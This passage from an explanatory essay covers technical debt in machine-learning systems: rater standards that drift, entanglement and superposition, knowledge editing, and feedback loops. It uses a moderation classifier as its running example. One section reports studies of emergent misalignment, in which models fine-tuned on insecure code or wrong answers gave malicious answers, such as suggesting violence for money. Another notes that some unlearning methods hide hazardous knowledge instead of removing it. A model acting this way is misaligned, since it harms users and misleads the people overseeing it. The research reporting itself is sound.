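and otherwise picks the better answer, leaving ties aside. Suppose the answers are worth 6 and 4. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks the first. If the threshold rises to 7, the same voter rejects both, while still thinking the first is better. A voter who reads more closely and notices more flaws can reach the same verdict with the old threshold, because both q_a and q_b fall. The votes can't separate these two causes.

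The model may also explain how rankings could hold steady while verdicts get harsher. From January to August 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner stayed flat (0.00 points a month). That share was less stable in 2023, falling by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when few people were voting, and later recovering about half of that. The evidence for stable rankings therefore comes mostly from 2024, which supplied 92% of the votes.

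Chen and colleagues could remove most of the drift because the models shared it. Of the 18 unchanged models with enough votes to study separately, 17 appeared to be getting significantly worse. For each model, the researchers used only pairs that did not include it to estimate how verdicts had changed from month to month, then subtracted those changes from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An evaluator can make the same correction by keeping a few unchanged models in every round of testing.

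People's standards kept pace with improvements in the models during the period studied. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last, although the later models were much better. The data end on 14 August 2024, so these votes can't show whether standards have kept pace with the large improvements since then.

### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

A shift in standards can make a system look better as well as worse. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, participants scored six AI-generated ideas in their own field and one idea from a published paper. The published idea was the same in both rounds, but participants didn't know it would reappear.

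After the first round, the team adjusted its automatic evaluator to match the participants' ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second round. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the score of the unchanged idea also rose, by 0.44 points. When the team subtracted each participant's own change on that idea, the second-round ideas scored 0.16 points lower, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

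The team couldn't demonstrate a lasting gain, but the study doesn't show that the gain was never real. The rise in the unchanged idea's score was not statistically significant either (p = 0.121). The 95% confidence interval for the corrected result runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the original gain of 0.29. Correcting each person's scores by a single repeated rating also adds noise, since participants' two ratings of the same idea often differed. Nearly half of the ideas appeared in both rounds, which left little room for improvement. Among ideas that appeared in only one round, the gain was 0.57 before correction and 0.12 after.

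Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much each of eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, contributed to the overall score, and found no significant change between rounds. The participants seem to have kept the same priorities and become, if anything, slightly more generous. The Arena voters became harsher, so we can't assume that standards always move in the same direction.

### Categories that widen as cases become rare

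Levari, Gilbert and colleagues shifted some students' standards in a laboratory experiment (*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, 2018). They showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they began showing some of the students fewer blue ones. Those students started to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while students who saw a constant mix did not.

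The effect persisted even when the researchers told students that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they instructed students to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common instead, the students' idea of blue narrowed. The same widening occurred when people judged whether faces were threatening, and when they acted as an ethics board, rejecting more of the ambiguous research proposals as unethical ones became rarer.

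One explanation is that people judge an item partly by how it ranks among others they have seen recently. If most dots are purple, a bluish-purple one is among the bluest. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes later work by Levari that supports this. The effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category also came to include more extreme examples, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position. Albrecht and Spektor also question how general the effect is, since other researchers found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's.

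Sometimes rarity has the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that people searching for something in an image usually miss a larger share of it when it is rare, because they become more reluctant to say they have found it. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous blood cells, reports that which effect occurs can depend on whether people learn after each case if they were right.

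If threats become rare on the discussion site, perhaps because the classifier removes them, moderators who seldom learn whether their verdicts were right may begin to see ordinary rudeness as abuse. They could sincerely believe this without having learned anything new about rudeness.

### Separating better understanding from other changes

Someone could accept all these results and still argue that they have little to do with technical debt, which only better understanding creates. Standards that shift merely because people are tired, used to better products or surrounded by milder cases don't reflect better understanding.

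This objection is largely right for several of these studies. Levari's students learned nothing new about blue, and the shift appeared even among those instructed and paid to be consistent. Rising expectations would explain the Arena votes well. Fatigue is a less likely explanation for either result, because the students who saw a constant mix judged just as many dots without changing, and the Arena newcomers were harsher from their first vote. The practitioners in Shankar's study provide the best evidence of better understanding, because they could point to an output and explain what their old criterion had missed. But the two who relaxed their rule from "all" proper nouns to "most" may have been settling for what the model could do.

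The objection also shows why we should treat raters' standards separately from developers' intentions. If a moderator becomes stricter without noticing, the concept the developers intended stays the same, but a classifier retrained on her labels may learn a boundary that neither she nor the developers chose.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use agreement statistics to learn why labels vary. For example, if people often contradict their earlier answers but still agree with each other, their values may have changed together, as might happen after a movement like #MeToo. To test this, two researchers classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications did not match the patterns of agreement, and the two often disagreed with each other. Researchers can use such statistics to detect unstable labels, but not yet to explain why they are unstable.

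An experiment could do better by giving only some people the new facts. Suppose the abuse team's moderators label 500 old threads, some containing mockery and others containing swearing or mild rudeness. Over the next month, half of the moderators, chosen at random, read other mocking threads along with a note of which members later left the site. The rest read the same threads without the notes. After a day off, everyone labels the original 500 again. The possible causes predict different results:

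| Cause | Expected change on the second labelling |
|---|---|
| Random inconsistency | Both groups change some labels, about equally in each direction |
| Fatigue | Both groups shift, and the shift fades after rest |
| Adaptation to recent cases | Both groups shift by about the same amount |
| Better understanding | The group with the notes shifts further, mainly on mockery |

The swearing and rudeness matter because reading about people who left might make moderators stricter about everything. Finally, the team could show each moderator her two undated verdicts on a thread and ask which better serves the aim of keeping members from driving each other away. A moderator who has learned something should usually choose the later verdict and be able to explain why.

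None of the studies above did all of this. Levari and colleagues varied what people saw while keeping their workload the same, but did not give them new facts about what they were judging. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which people use stronger or weaker models and then rate the same saved answers. They also suggest including answers with known flaws to tell whether people have raised their thresholds or are reading more closely. People who find more of the flaws than before are reading more closely, while people who find the same flaws but reject more answers have raised their thresholds.

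### Why comparisons age better than verdicts

A comparative label records which of two items is better, and an absolute label records whether one item is acceptable. Suppose a moderator scores each thread for severity and calls it abusive if the score is at least r. Thread A scores 3 and thread B scores 2. When r is 2.5, only A is abusive. If r drops to 1.5, B becomes abusive too, and its old label is now wrong. The label "A is worse than B" is still right because it doesn't depend on r. The same happens if r stays at 2.5 but the moderator becomes harsher and adds a point to every score.

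People's choices may be less stable than this arithmetic implies. Chen and colleagues note that a higher threshold also changes which Arena votes pick a winner, so their model does not guarantee stable rankings. The flat trend in 2024 is the evidence that rankings held up, at least on average.

Comparisons offer much less protection when people change their minds about what matters. Suppose severity combines two scores:

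severity = w₁ × insult + w₂ × coordination

Thread A contains a mild insult from one user and scores 3 for insult and 0 for coordination. Thread C contains group mockery and scores 0 for insult and 8 for coordination. The old guideline gave coordination no weight (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0), so the severities are 3 and 0, and A is worse. Once the team decides that coordination matters and sets w₂ to 0.5, the severities are 3 and 4, so C is worse and the old comparison is outdated, as are the old verdicts.

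The stable weights that Zhang and colleagues found are therefore encouraging for comparative labels, but only over a few weeks and among scientists who had been given no reason to reconsider their priorities. Comparisons would have protected the abuse team's data from moderators gradually becoming stricter, but not from the discovery about mockery, because that discovery changed the team's weights.

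Comparisons also don't set a classifier's threshold. A ranking of threads from mildest to worst doesn't determine which ones to remove, so the team would still need some absolute verdicts. Chen and colleagues recommend asking raters, on every item, for a forced choice between two answers and a separate judgement of whether each is acceptable. The abuse team could keep its old comparisons as long as its priorities stayed the same, and ask moderators for new verdicts on a small sample whenever it needed to change the threshold.

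## Why one category cannot be revised on its own

The abuse team wants to change how its classifier treats mockery without changing anything else. Entanglement makes this difficult, because the weights used to classify mockery also help classify other kinds of message. Sculley and colleagues call this the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle.

### What the principle covers

Adding an input to a model, removing one or shifting its usual values can change the weight that training gives to all the other inputs. Sculley and colleagues applied the same principle to the settings that control training, how a team samples and selects its data, when training stops, and almost any other adjustment. By the same reasoning, relabelling some of the old threads changes the whole model.

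Even correcting a faulty input can do harm. Suppose the classifier uses another team's estimates of members' ages, and those estimates run five years too high. The classifier learned from the inflated ages, so it treats a member with an estimated age of 20 as a 15-year-old. When the other team fixes its error, the classifier starts treating real 20-year-olds as if they were 15.

A team might try to contain such effects by giving each part of the problem its own model and combining the answers. Sculley and colleagues suggest this for problems that divide naturally, but warn that combining the models also entangles them. Suppose three classifiers vote on each message, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is wrong on 2.8% of messages. Engineers then cut the first classifier's error rate to 8%, but all its remaining mistakes fall on messages that the second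 classifier also gets wrong. No classifier has become less accurate, but the majority is now wrong on 8.2% of messages.

They also suggest tracking changes in a model's predictions separately for different kinds of case, because the cases that should stay the same usually far outnumber the ones that should change. In the abuse team's sample of 10,000 messages, the new guideline turned 550 correct verdicts into errors and left 9,050 correct. If retraining fixes 500 of the 550 but introduces errors in 2% of the 9,050, the team gains 500 correct verdicts and loses 181. If it introduced errors in about 5.5% of the 9,050, the losses would cancel the gains.

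### How a discarded idea survives in the data

Suppose the discussion site also has a simple model that scores messages for hostility. It adds up two features, the amount of swearing (x₁) and the number of insults (x₂), with a weight of 1 on each:

score = x₁ + x₂

The features are standardized, so each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Messages with more swearing tend to contain more insults, with a correlation of 0.8.

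The team then decides that swearing isn't hostile in itself. It drops x₁ and retrains the model on x₂ alone, but keeps the old scores as labels. The weight that best fits those scores, in the usual sense of minimizing the squared error, is

w = Cov(x₁ + x₂, x₂) / Var(x₂) = 0.8 + 1 = 1.8

The weight on insults has risen from 1 to 1.8 because the old scores still count swearing, and the number of insults in a message is a good predictor of how much swearing it contains.

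The smaller model still accounts for 90% of the variance in the old scores. If the features follow a bell curve and the site hides every message that scores 2 or more, the original model hid 14.6% of messages and the retrained one hides 13.3%. A model that gave insults their intended weight of 1 would hide 2.3%. The team could fix this by raising the threshold, but only because the model has a single feature left. If it had a third feature with a weight of 1, such as readers' complaints, that was unrelated to the other two, insults would count 1.8 times as much as complaints, and changing the threshold would not correct that.

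Dropping the input did little because the outdated idea was in the labels. If the team rescored the old messages without regard to swearing, training would give insults a weight of 1 and swearing a weight of 0, even with the swearing feature still in the model. To remove an outdated idea from a model, developers therefore have to remove it from the labels, and they don't need to delete the input that seems to carry it.

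The example also shows that the principle is overstated. If the correlation between swearing and insults is ρ, dropping one changes the other's weight from 1 to 1 + ρ, so the weight would stay at 1 if they were uncorrelated. Sculley and colleagues write that "No inputs are ever really independent". That is probably true, but a weak correlation changes the weight only slightly, and a team may be able to ignore the change.

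The team could instead have set the weight on swearing to 0 by hand, without retraining. That would leave the weight on insults at 1, as intended, but it works only if each weight reflects its own feature alone. Sculley and colleagues point out that when two features are correlated and only one is the real cause, many learning methods credit both equally or choose the wrong one. If the old scores had depended on swearing alone and training had split the credit, the weight on insults would still include some of the credit for swearing.

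### Superposition

Editing a neural network by hand is harder because its weights don't belong to named features. Researchers who looked at single neurons, the units of the network, often found that one neuron responded to seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed an influential explanation called superposition. In their account, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by storing each feature as a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across several neurons, with the directions overlapping a little.

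Two neurons, for example, can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network reads how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the neurons' activity by that feature's direction and adding up the results. If only B is present, the reading for B is 1 and the reading for A is −0.5. The network can treat negative readings as zero, but if A and B are both present, each reading is only 0.5. The overlap therefore does no harm as long as the features rarely occur together.

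Suppose an engineer removes A by switching off the first neuron, the only one that A uses. The readings for B and C then fall from 1 to 0.75. In a large network, an edit for mockery could disturb unrelated features in the same way.

The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can respond to several things without superposition. In one possible case, the features' directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with single neurons. Each neuron would then respond to a mix of features, but an engineer who found the right direction could remove one feature without weakening the rest. How entangled the features are therefore depends on how they are arranged, which researchers can't determine just from seeing that neurons respond to several things.

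### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers can also test for entanglement by training a model on one subject and questioning it about others. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the answer contains a security flaw the user did not ask for. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

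*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% across 48 questions the researchers fixed in advance. When they trained a model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The flawed code alone therefore doesn't explain the change, which seems to have depended on what the examples implied about whoever was answering.

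Other training data have produced the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to questions in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. Wrong answers in every field caused broad misalignment, while correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a model for giving wrong answers, without training it on examples of them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to general questions were then misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good answers in the same fields.

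But in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), only two of 12 open models trained on insecure code became misaligned in both of two training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Misalignment also tended to appear late. In the seven runs where it appeared, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment, so the researchers recommend stopping training early. Their statistical comparison of scores could have missed a small change at those checkpoints.

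Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions from the training subject. They calculated each change as a share of the largest increase possible:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. It showed no clear relationship with model size, though the largest model tested had only 70 billion parameters. The near-zero result may be partly due to the training method, which left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched. The results also depended on the choice of questions. Models trained on insecure code averaged no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions, yet their score for discriminatory behaviour rose by 0.18.

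Researchers still disagree about why training a model on one narrow subject changes its behavior on others. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features. One feature that grew stronger, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in text by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. On this account, the model already has a general representation of a malicious speaker, and training on bad advice makes it more active on every subject.

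Another explanation is that general misalignment is easier to learn than misbehaviour confined to one task. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), earlier researchers found that the general solution is more stable and fits the training data with less error. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by varying the learning rate schedule. They found no run in which the model behaved meaningfully better on other subjects while fitting the narrow data equally well.

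Nadaf tried to block the spread directly. In one open model, before any harmful training, he found a small set of directions that separated reckless speakers from careful ones in four unrelated fields. Removing those directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made almost no difference. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention blocked the narrow change along with the broad one.

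That result is less decisive than it looks, because Nadaf measured both changes by how aligned the answers were, so anything that generally improved the model's answers would lower both. He also failed to reproduce the contrast with the security course. His model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the supposedly harmless version.

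These experiments show that a model can learn something much broader than the subject of its examples. The training data were harmful, and harmless data in the same fields had little effect, so the experiments aren't evidence that teaching a classifier about mockery would make it malicious. But if the abuse team relabels 500 mocking threads, the classifier might learn that coordinated ridicule is abusive, or that jokes are, or that quoting another member is, since all three rules could fit the new labels. The team can find out which it learned by testing it on friendly jokes and ordinary quotations, and can make the broader rules harder to learn by including such cases in the training data.

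### Edited facts and the facts that depend on them

Fine-tuning can spread a change too far, but some methods don't spread it far enough. Knowledge editing techniques change a particular fact in a language model without retraining the whole model. Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, pointed out that changing one fact usually means others should change too. They built a test called RippleEdits to check whether those other facts also change in the edited model.

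*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains the test with the musician Prince. Suppose an engineer edits a model so that it names a different person as Prince's sibling. The model should then give the new person's profession when asked what Prince's sibling does. It should also name that person as the sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson", Prince's full name, and of the founder of Paisley Park Records, which was Prince's label. But its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same.

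Cohen and colleagues found that leading editing methods often failed to make these related changes, and the problem has persisted. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) reports that models handle an edited fact much better than the facts that follow from it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that write by filling in blanks instead of working from left to right. The models scored 33% and 50% on the logical consequences of successfully edited facts, although these figures rest on only nine and eight facts, respectively.

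Edits can also change facts they should leave alone. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses "ripple effect" for this opposite problem, which it treats as something to eliminate. A successful edit has to avoid both failures. The identities of Prince's sibling and mother are closely related facts, but only one should change.

This evidence complicates the claim that changing anything changes everything. After an edit, some facts that depend on it may stay the same, while something unrelated may change by accident. The abuse team would see an equivalent failure if its classifier caught the old mocking threads but missed the same behaviour when members used pictures or referred to their target by a nickname.

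### Neurons with one main job

The case for entanglement inside the network has weakened since superposition became the standard explanation. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread much of the early evidence. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

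Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and offers the percentage only as a rough guide, since it depends on how much weak activity to include and on what counts as one thing. His larger claim is that a neuron responds to several things because it starts by detecting one pattern and then extends to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On his reading, the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both.

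Other researchers have found supporting evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe a model's computation as compactly as sparse autoencoder features do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied a different Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay. They found that most neurons have either a single function or one that matters far more than the rest, though some have several unrelated meanings.

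*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic, examines both what activates a model's neurons and what they contribute to its output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Single facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

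Not everyone accepts the optimistic reading. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. These objections are mainly about how much of a network anyone can explain. A network could have tidy neurons and still be mostly unexplained, because explaining it also requires knowing how the neurons work together.

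### Whether clean parts can be changed alone

Even if most neurons have one job, changing the ones for mockery could affect other outputs, because a neuron with one job can have many uses. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in an open Llama model that adds the name "John" to the output. It helps the model name both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An engineer who weakened this neuron to correct a mistake about the program could cause the model to get the Gospel's author wrong. Ordinary software has the same problem when several parts of a program call one function, but a programmer can search for every call.

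If neurons grow into neighbouring ideas, as in Cammarata's account, editing one should mostly damage closely related concepts. Under superposition, the edit might instead disturb something unrelated. Damage to related concepts is easier to predict, but it may be no easier to avoid when revising a category, because revisions usually move a boundary between such concepts. For example, the abuse team wants to separate mockery from friendly teasing, but a neuron that detects only "joking at someone's expense" would respond to both.

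The connections may also be messier than the neurons. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) note that a model's parts communicate through a shared channel with far fewer dimensions than there are features. The connections between features would therefore overlap even if researchers had a perfect list of features. Some would link features that have no useful relation to each other, and these could mislead an engineer who traced connections to see what an edit might affect.

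A larger model can also leave an engineer with many more neurons to check, even if they make up a smaller share of the network. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs, for each piece of text it processes, to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold.

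Most developers revise a model by training it, and training isn't limited to neurons an engineer has picked out. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), fine-tuning reused functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining. If the classifier already has a neuron for sarcasm, making that neuron count more towards "abusive" may be an easy way to fit the new labels on mockery. The classifier would then rate sarcastic film reviews as more abusive too, even though the neuron's own function hasn't changed.

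Clean neurons would still help the team choose test cases, because it could look up what else activates a neuron before changing it. If the sarcasm neuron also responds to film reviews, the test set should include them. In a similar use, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it. Looking at neurons can therefore reveal a failed repair that would not show in the model's ordinary answers.

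Even a perfect editing tool would need someone to specify which verdicts should change. Cohen and colleagues found it unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect. The abuse team's decision about mockery raises similar questions, which the team didn't discuss at its meeting. Thirty members might quote a politician's slogans back at him, or tease a moderator who has banned one of their friends. Until the team decides whether those threads are abusive, nobody can say whether a classifier that flags them has learned the new category correctly or applied it too broadly.

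## How an outdated category reproduces itself in new data

Suppose the abuse team agrees on exactly what counts as mockery and decides to train a new classifier. It needs newly labelled messages, and the easiest source is the site's own moderation records. But the old classifier selected which messages the moderators reviewed, so those records were shaped by the old definition of abuse. Through this feedback loop, a new model can learn a category that everyone on the team has abandoned.

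### Direct and hidden loops

In a direct feedback loop, as Sculley and colleagues define it, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. The abuse classifier does this. In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the world. One system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. If engineers improve the product system, visitors click on different things, and the review system changes in response to their clicks. The two systems may even belong to different companies. If two investment firms use models to predict share prices, a bug in one firm's model can change that firm's trades, which can change the other firm's trades.

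Undeclared consumers of a model's output can also create hidden feedback loops. If the system that ranks threads on the discussion site used the classifier's scores without the abuse team's knowledge, mocking threads scored "harmless" would get more readers and more replies in the same style. The team would later collect those replies as examples of ordinary conversation.

Sculley and colleagues warn that feedback loops are harder to detect when they work gradually, which may happen when developers rarely update a model. If the team retrained its classifier every night, someone might notice within a week that it had stopped flagging mockery. If the team retrains once a year, the effect appears long after its cause, and by then the site has new members, moderators and features that could also explain it.

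A small trial of a new model may not reveal the loop either. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that most users in such a trial still get recommendations from the old model, which continues to shape their behaviour and the data for future training. A better model can therefore look worse than it would after a full launch, and the bias often favours the model already in use.

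*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, by Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, proposes a more direct test. Engineers add a small random amount to each prediction before the system uses it, then check whether the model's next predictions depend on what they added. Because the additions are random, only feedback can produce such a link. The researchers tried this on logs from a classifier in a working search engine, but they had added artificial feedback to the logs, so they showed that the method can find a loop, not that the search engine had one. They also kept the model fixed between predictions. The abuse team's loop passes through retraining, so the team would have to wait for the next classifier to see any effect.

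### Reviewing only what the classifier flags

Suppose 10,000 new messages include 300 that are part of coordinated mockery, and the old classifier flags 30 of these. Moderators review only flagged messages. They follow the new guideline, so they mark all 30 as abusive. The site stores every unflagged message as harmless, including the other 270.

The next classifier therefore trains on 30 mocking messages labelled abusive and 270 labelled harmless, and it estimates that such a message has a 10% chance of being abusive. If it flags messages only at 50% or more, it flags none of them. The site then stores all 300 mocking messages in the following batch as harmless, and the estimate falls to zero. The moderators applied the new guideline correctly to every message they reviewed, but the classifier now misses more mockery than before. The site can't detect this from its records, because they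 list the missed messages as harmless.

This calculation assumes that the classifier can't distinguish the 30 messages from the other 270. If the 30 all quote a swear word, the next classifier may learn to flag mockery that contains swearing. It would keep catching about 30 messages in every 300, so the category would stay out of date but not get worse.

Researchers call the underlying difficulty the selective labels problem. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) say it arises when past decisions hide the true outcome in some cases. Courts, for instance, learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge released that defendant. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017, and notes that medical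 researchers had long studied a closely related problem, verification bias. Doctors may know for certain whether a patient has a disease only if they sent that patient for a definitive test.

The discussion site makes the problem worse by assigning a label to messages nobody has reviewed. It should first treat those messages as unlabelled. The training data would then contain 30 mocking messages, all labelled abusive, and the next classifier might well flag more mockery.

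But it would still learn only from messages that the old classifier flagged, and those may be unusual. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, proved that a model trained only on accepted cases can end up as far from the correct model as its range of settings allows. This can happen in a single round of retraining, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model. For lending, they propose assuming a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying and training against the worst case in that range. In their experiments, this performed almost as well as knowing every outcome. But the method works better with narrower ranges, and the abuse team knows little about the messages it never reviewed.

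A random audit would supply some of that knowledge. If moderators also read a random 1% of the unflagged messages, they read about 100 more messages and find, on average, 2.7 of the 270 missed ones. Because the audit samples one message in 100, the team gives each missed message it finds a weight of 100 in training. On average, these weighted examples count as much as all 270 missed messages would with the right label.

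With so few messages, any one audit is unreliable, and the team would find no mockery about 7% of the time (0.99²⁷⁰). It could combine ten batches to get about 27 examples, or audit some messages at a higher rate. For example, if all the mockery was in threads where many users reply to one member, the team could read 10% of the unflagged messages in those threads. It would then find about 27 examples in a single batch and give each a weight of 10.

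Weighting can't replace the audit. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail with selective labels. A common correction gives more weight to reviewed cases of a kind that people seldom review, but if nobody ever reviews that kind, there are no cases to weight. A second decision-maker can sometimes help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that when one decision-maker leaves a case unlabelled, another with a different rule might have labelled it. If some of the site's moderators also browse threads themselves, the cases they find could supply some of the missing labels.

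The auditors must also use the new guideline, or they will mark the mockery they find as acceptable.

### How small differences can run away

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn of coloured balls to explain how a loop can turn a small difference into a large one. The balls represent a police force's records of crime in two areas, with one colour for each area. Each day an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour.

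Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of balls, and λ_A and λ_B the chances of finding a crime on a visit. The chance that the next ball added belongs to B is

n_B λ_B / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

Suppose a visit finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, and the urn starts with equal numbers of A and B balls. On average, 52.4% of the new balls are then B balls. Once B balls make up 52.4% of the urn, they make up 54.8% of the new balls on average. B's expected share of new balls is always larger than its share of the urn, and in the long run the officer goes only to B. If the two crime rates are equal, the urn settles at a random mixture that depends on the balls it started with, so the officer never learns that the areas have the same crime rate.

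Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Patrols in proportion to the estimates would have put 56.7% of officers in the busier of two areas, but in the urn model all of them eventually went there. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the police go. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the researchers' formula gives a share of about 60%, much closer to 56.7%, though they caution that real crime reports are noisy and skewed. Complaints from members could help the abuse team in the same way, if people who are mocked are roughly as likely to complain as people who are threatened.

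They correct for this by discarding records from each area in proportion to the time police spend there. Suppose the two areas have equal crime and officers spend 90% of their time in A. They find 90 crimes in A for every 10 in B. Discarding 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B leaves nine from each. In simulations, this brought both the urn and a commercial program, PredPol, close to each area's true share of crime. It could not help a classifier that flags no mockery, because there would be no records of mockery to keep.

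All of this is theory and simulation. The researchers used historical crime records, but they did not follow what a police force did after adopting the software.

### Stable models and optimal models

In the urn model, patrols change which crimes the police record but not how many crimes people commit. Some predictions also change the outcome they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction*.

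"Performative Prediction" distinguishes a stable model from an optimal one. A model is stable if retraining it on the data its use produces gives the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower average error when each is measured on the data its own use would produce.

Their example is a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θX, where θ is the number it learns. The prediction also affects the coin, whose true chance of heads is

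½ + μX + εθX

Here μ is the coin's original bias and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect. Each retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and θ starts at 0.2, it moves to 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable value:

θ_stable = μ / (1 − ε) = 0.25

The optimal value is larger:

θ_optimal = μ / (1 − 2ε) ≈ 0.33

The average squared error is 0.1875 for the stable model and 0.1833 for the optimal one. When X is +1, the optimal model predicts an 83% chance of heads, but the true chance is 77%. It still has the lower error because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided, which makes the coin easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to accuracy, not to whether anyone benefits. For example, a bank could make its predictions more accurate by making some borrowers more certain to default.

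Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is well behaved enough. Outside those conditions, retraining may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a case with no stable model. It notes that the sudden jumps responsible are common when people act on whether a prediction crosses a threshold. The abuse team could face a similar problem. If the classifier starts removing mockery, the mockers may give up. The next training set would then contain no mockery, the next classifier might stop flagging it, and the mockers could return.

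*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can also be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, and gives an example in which methods that look for stable models find the worst possible model. Developers may have trouble noticing this because data from the model in use generally provide no information about how another model would perform once people started using it, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) explains.

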